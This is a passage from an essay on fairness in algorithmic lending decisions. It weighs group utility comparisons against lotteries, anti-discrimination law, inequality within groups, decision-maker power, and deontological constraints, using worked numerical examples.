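An applicant in group A with a 0.7 chance of repaying gets no loan under either the lender's ordinary threshold of 0.8 or the rule that gives the extra loans to group B. She misses the same expected gain of 4 either way, but only under the second rule does an applicant with the same chance of repaying get a loan for being in group B. If that wrongs her, we can't tell from her own utilities.

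One reply is that her complaint is only about a comparison, so the lender could satisfy it by levelling down and refusing the 40 applicants in group B as well. This is a good reply if the alternative is no extra loans at all, but it is weaker if the alternative is the lottery, which would have given her an even chance of a loan, worth 2 to her.

A better reply is that group membership can indicate something that matters morally. If applicants in group B have fewer other lenders to turn to, a refusal harms them more, and the lender has a reason to give them priority. But the lender could ask each applicant about her other options and give the same priority to people in group A who have none. If it uses group membership as a shortcut, it will refuse some people with greater need. The reply therefore justifies different cut-offs only when the lender can't assess need directly, or when the reason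 concerns the group itself, such as compensation for past exclusion.

### What the law allows

In 1981 the United States Employment Service began reporting test scores as percentiles within each applicant's ethnic group, a practice known as race-norming. In the lending example, an applicant with a 0.7 chance ranks behind 40 people in group A but only 20 in group B, so race-norming would give that applicant a higher percentile in B.

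Congress ended the practice in the *Civil Rights Act of 1991*, which bars employers from adjusting the scores of employment tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. For jobs, this rules out Su's separate cut-offs and any bonus added to a test score, but the provision doesn't cover loans or college places.

The same Act also covers disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral affects groups unequally. An employer whose practice has this effect must show that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, and can still be liable for refusing to adopt a suitable alternative. An employer may therefore have to defend a single cut-off that excludes more of one group, but can't correct the imbalance by setting a separate cut-off for that group. It could lower the cut-off for everyone,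 but in the lending example a common cut-off of 0.7 leaves the gap at 1.6.

A rule from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), effective from 21 July 2026, amends the regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the law firm Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, the rule removes liability for disparate impact under that Act. Lenders had used special purpose credit programmes to reach underserved groups, and the rule also limits those that select customers by characteristics such as race, sex or religion. The bonus for group B would resemble such a programme.

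In August, seven other agencies withdrew guidance from 2022 that had encouraged these programmes, as Volkova (2026) reports in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*. The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims that month, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Lenders now face less federal pressure to reduce a gap between groups and have less freedom to consider group membership when doing so.

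The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations are suing to overturn the CFPB's rule. Their suit, filed on 29 October, was the second against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Their lawyers' press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), argues that credit discrimination persists and that the old rules helped to reduce it.

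The European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The directive also lets member states take positive action to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin.

The Court of Justice has set limits on positive action in cases about women in public employment. In *Marschall* (1997) it allowed a preference for women among equally qualified candidates where women were under-represented, as long as a man's individual circumstances could still decide the matter in his favour. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule that put a sufficiently qualified woman ahead of a better-qualified man. If we apply this reasoning to the lender, preferring group B among applicants with a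 0.7 chance looks more defensible than passing over someone in group A with a 0.9 chance. We can't tell the two policies apart by the utility gap, because either can close it.

### Two patients and one kidney

The lottery among the 80 applicants seems fair partly because everyone has a chance. But the group averages would be the same if the lender gave 20 loans in each group to the applicants whose surnames come first in the alphabet, even though the rest would then have no chance instead of a one-in-two chance.

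The economist Peter Diamond raised this problem in 1967 against Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, in which an impartial observer has an equal chance of being anyone affected. Borah (2019), in *Individual Sense of Justice and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer*, illustrates the objection with two equally deserving patients, Tom and Bob, who both need the one available kidney. Suppose getting the kidney has utility 1 and going without has utility 0. If the doctors give it to Tom, the observer's expected utility is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. If they toss a coin, each patient's expected utility is 0.5, so the observer's is too. She should therefore be indifferent between the two, but most of us think the coin toss is fairer.

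The indifference follows from the independence axiom. The toss gives the kidney to either Tom or Bob. If these results are equally good, a gamble between them can't be better than either. Diamond accepted the axiom for a person's own choices but not for society's.

In 1975, Harsanyi replied that the axiom holds for society too, because people who choose on behalf of others have even more reason to be rational. He also thought an actual lottery unnecessary, because life can be seen as a lottery in which each person had an equal chance of being born in anyone's position. This second argument is weak, because Bob's chance of having been Tom is imaginary, and a doctor who gave the kidney to a friend could offer Bob the same consolation. A utilitarian has a better argument, which is that lotteries prevent favouritism and reassure the public. But that doesn't explain why the toss seems fairer even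 when nobody would learn how the doctors chose.

Later economists therefore changed the theory. In one approach that Borah describes, by Epstein and Segal and by Grant and colleagues, society applies a curved function to each person's expected utility before averaging. If the function is a square root, the coin toss scores √0.5, or about 0.71, and giving the kidney to Tom scores 0.5. This produces the right answer, but it violates independence, and once the coin has landed in Tom's favour, anyone who reapplies the function will prefer to toss again.

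The philosopher John Broome suggested counting the unfairness as part of the outcome. Suppose going without the kidney is worth 0 to Bob if he had a fair chance, but −0.2 if the doctors passed him over. The total is then 1 for the toss and 0.8 for simply choosing Tom. Independence still holds, and the doctors don't need a second toss, because Bob has had his chance. But the same rejection now has two values, depending on how the doctors reached it, so a table with four cells is no longer enough.

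Borah's approach starts from what individuals prefer. In experiments, many people who could keep a sum of money for certain gave another person some chance of getting it, about 10 per cent on average. Tom might prefer a 90 per cent chance of the kidney to certainty, so that Bob has some chance of getting it. Borah shows how to combine such preferences into a measure of social welfare. But if Tom and Bob were both entirely selfish, the coin toss would still seem fairer, so its fairness can't depend only on their preferences.

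### Lotteries when claims are unequal

Suppose the lender has one loan left and two applicants, to whom it is worth 8 and 4. Broome proposed that people's chances should be roughly in proportion to their claims. In *Fair Bias*, Segal (2004) treats the proportion as exact and asks which measure of social welfare would lead to it. If claims are proportional to utilities, that measure is the sum of the square roots of expected utilities. If society instead maximises the product of expected utilities, both people always get an even chance.

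| Society maximises | Chance for the applicant who gains 8 | Chance for the applicant who gains 4 | Total expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of expected utilities | 100% | 0% | 8 |
| The sum of their square roots | 67% | 33% | 6.7 |
| Their product | 50% | 50% | 6 |

These are the cases α = 0, 0.5 and 1 of alpha fairness, applied to people's prospects before the lottery. Segal prefers the square roots because they respond to how much is at stake. He imagines a boat that can carry either two 100-pound people or one 200-pound person. The square roots give the pair an 80 per cent chance of rescue, and the product gives them 67 per cent. In a case like this, Broome would save the larger number without a lottery, which suggests that fairness of chances can be outweighed when lives are at stake.

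So a theory of utilities can accommodate Diamond's objection only if it evaluates how people's chances are distributed or how the decision came about, and a group's average utility measures neither.

### Inequality inside a group

Equal averages can also hide differences between a group's members. When the lender gives all 40 extra loans to group B, both averages are 3.2, but 60 people in A get nothing, compared with 40 in B.

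Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, show that a fairness rule can increase inequality. In one of their examples, an employer pays 0.7 for each worker hired, and a worker's productivity can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Group 1 has 25 people at each level, and group 2 has 50 people at level 1 and 50 at level 2. A person's outcome is her productivity, plus 1 if she is hired. The employer at first hires everyone whose productivity is above 0.7. A reform then requires the people hired from each group to have the same average productivity, a version of predictive parity.

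| | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Hired in groups 1 and 2 | 75 and 100 | 75 and 50 |
| Average productivity of those hired | 2 and 1.5 | 2 and 2 |
| Average outcome in groups 1 and 2 | 2.25 and 2.5 | 2.25 and 2 |
| Variance of outcomes among all 200 people | 1.23 | 1.61 |

Under the reform, 50 people in group 2 lose their jobs and nobody benefits. The less productive half of the group loses out, so the group becomes more unequal. Comparing average utilities would not have revealed this, since the gap is 0.25 before and after the reform and only changes direction.

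Kasy and Abebe find something similar in the COMPAS data. They estimate how risk scores affect time in jail, and how jail time would change if the scores predicted rearrest perfectly. The difference between black and white defendants' average jail time would stay at about 23 days. But the interquartile range, the difference in jail time between the defendants a quarter and three quarters of the way up the distribution, would grow from 25 to 60 days. These estimates assume that defendants with the same recorded features received different scores for reasons unrelated to their jail time, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption. Also, someone who thinks reoffending justifies more jail time would not call all of the extra inequality unfair.

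We don't have to average utilities. With a utility for each person, we can count how many people fall below a minimum, compare smaller subgroups, or use a welfare measure that gives priority to the worst-off. This answers most of the objection, but leaves open whether to measure inequality before or after the outcomes are known. Group A's 40 safest applicants all have an expected utility of 8, but later 36 of them are at +10 and four are at −10. We will see inequality among them only if we care about results, not just fair chances.

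### Who chooses the objective?

Kasy and Abebe also object that the usual criteria take the decision-maker's goal as given. If an employer could predict perfectly which applicants were productive, and hired exactly those, everyone hired in either group would be productive. Predictive parity would therefore hold, however unequal the groups were and whatever had made them unequal.

Giving decision subjects their own utilities is a partial answer. A lender with perfect foresight would lend to 70 of the 100 people in group A and 58 of the 100 in group B, and every loan would be worth 10 to the borrower. The average utility per person would be 7.0 in group A and 5.8 in group B, a gap of 1.2 even though the lender made no mistakes.

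Someone has to decide what counts as the good state, which loans to offer and how much profit is enough. A credit union run by its borrowers might adopt the applicants' threshold of 0.5, while a bank run for its shareholders would choose 0.8. We can learn how each choice affects applicants by comparing the two groups' utilities, but not who had the right to make that choice.

Kasy and Abebe suggest measuring power by the weights on people's utilities that would make a lender's decisions optimal. Hu and Chen calculate similar weights. A lender that refuses an applicant with a 0.7 chance of repaying acts as if a unit of her utility counted for less than an eighth of a unit of its own. If it gives the extra loans only to group B, it acts as if a unit of utility counted for more than an eighth for people in B and less than an eighth for people in A.

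Such weights show whose interests a decision serves, but not who has power over it. If a regulator forced the lender to make the loans, the applicants' implied weights would rise even if nobody had consulted the applicants. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) studies decision-makers whose objective is to reduce inequality or raise welfare. That objective removes the conflict between profit and equality, but someone still has to choose the measure of inequality and appoint the decision-maker.

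Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that we can assess the harms of decision-making algorithms only in their organisational and political contexts. In his view, an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. Utilities improve on error rates because they are meant to describe what happens to people. But they have to come from studying the institution, since the same refusal can matter much more where applicants cannot appeal.

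### Wrongs that change no outcome

If one lender underestimates group B's chances of repaying and another dislikes the group, but both make the same decisions, every applicant has the same utility under both. Yet many people would say that the second lender wrongs the applicants in a way the first does not, because it refuses them out of dislike.

American employment law treats a discriminatory reason for a decision as a wrong even when it made no difference to the result. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, an employer breaks the law if race or sex was a motivating factor in a decision, even if other factors also motivated it. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court can't award damages or order it to hire the person. But the court can still declare the decision unlawful, order the employer to stop the practice and make it pay legal fees.

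People can also object to how a decision-maker treats them during the process. The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) separates the fairness of an allocation from procedural fairness, which includes consistency and the possibility of reversing a decision, and from informational fairness, which includes explanations. A lender that refuses to explain its decision or to correct an error in an applicant's file may treat her unfairly even if it would still have refused her with a correct file.

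These examples reflect a dispute about consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, contrast it with deontological theories, which forbid or require some actions whatever their results. They find both kinds of reasoning in machine learning. A rule against using group membership restricts decisions regardless of their results. Criteria such as equal opportunity do consider results, but only the immediate ones for the people being decided about, and they treat one statistic as all that matters.

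A utility table corrects the last of these faults but often keeps the other two. It usually leaves out the borrower's family, house prices in her neighbourhood and the effects of easy credit years later. Card and Smith mention the subprime mortgage crisis as a warning of what lenders can do when they ignore long-term and systemic effects. A consequentialist would want to include all of these, so leaving them out is not an objection to utilities in principle, but prejudice and disrespect are harder to include.

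### Richer utilities or fixed limits?

One way to include these kinds of unfairness is to lower the utility of a refusal that comes from prejudice, say from 0 to −3. This is reasonable if the applicant finds out and feels insulted, but she may never find out. We could lower the utility anyway, arguing that prejudice is bad for her whether or not she knows about it. The number then records a moral judgement we had already made, and we can't use the calculation to check whether that judgement is right.

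Giving the wrong of a prejudiced refusal a negative utility also means that preventing other wrongs can outweigh it. Suppose that a lender could prevent five prejudiced refusals at another bank by making one itself, perhaps to please an important investor. If each refusal has a utility of −3, making one to prevent five raises the total by 12. Someone who believes that applicants have a right to unprejudiced treatment will say that the lender still must not do it. The philosopher Robert Nozick made this point in 1974, when he distinguished respecting rights from minimising the total number of violations. To reach that conclusion from utilities, the lender would have to count its own violations as worse than other people's, which would abandon the impartial point of view that Card and Smith take to be part of consequentialism.

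Consequentialists can reply that such cases look different once we count all the consequences. Card and Smith make this reply about killing one patient to save five others, arguing that such a policy would have terrible wider effects. They also describe rule consequentialism, which asks which general rules would have the best results instead of judging each act separately. A ban on prejudiced refusals, with no exceptions, might well be such a rule, because lenders who could make exceptions would abuse them. This explains why we should want firm rules in practice, but it makes the applicant's right not to be refused out of prejudice depend on how lenders would behave. Many people think she would have that right even if her lender could be trusted not to abuse exceptions.

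The alternative is to treat rights as constraints. Card and Smith note that we can describe deontological theories this way, as limits on which actions or policies are permitted. The lender first rules out decisions that would wrong someone, then uses utilities to choose among the rest. If it must treat people with the same chance alike, for instance, it has to choose the lottery for the 40 extra loans. Group B's average is then 2.4 instead of 3.2, and group A's is 4.0. Higher utilities can't override equal treatment under this approach, and supporters of equal treatment can see how much group B loses.

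Constraints need a justification too. Card and Smith report the standard criticism that deontological theories can't justify the particular constraints they set and sometimes lead to worse outcomes. This criticism is weaker against a ban on refusing people out of dislike, because the ban doesn't harm applicants and lenders have little reason to object to losing the freedom to be prejudiced. It is stronger against a ban on all use of group membership, which can deprive a disadvantaged group of loans that would help it. Supporters of that ban have to explain why being treated alike matters more than the loans.
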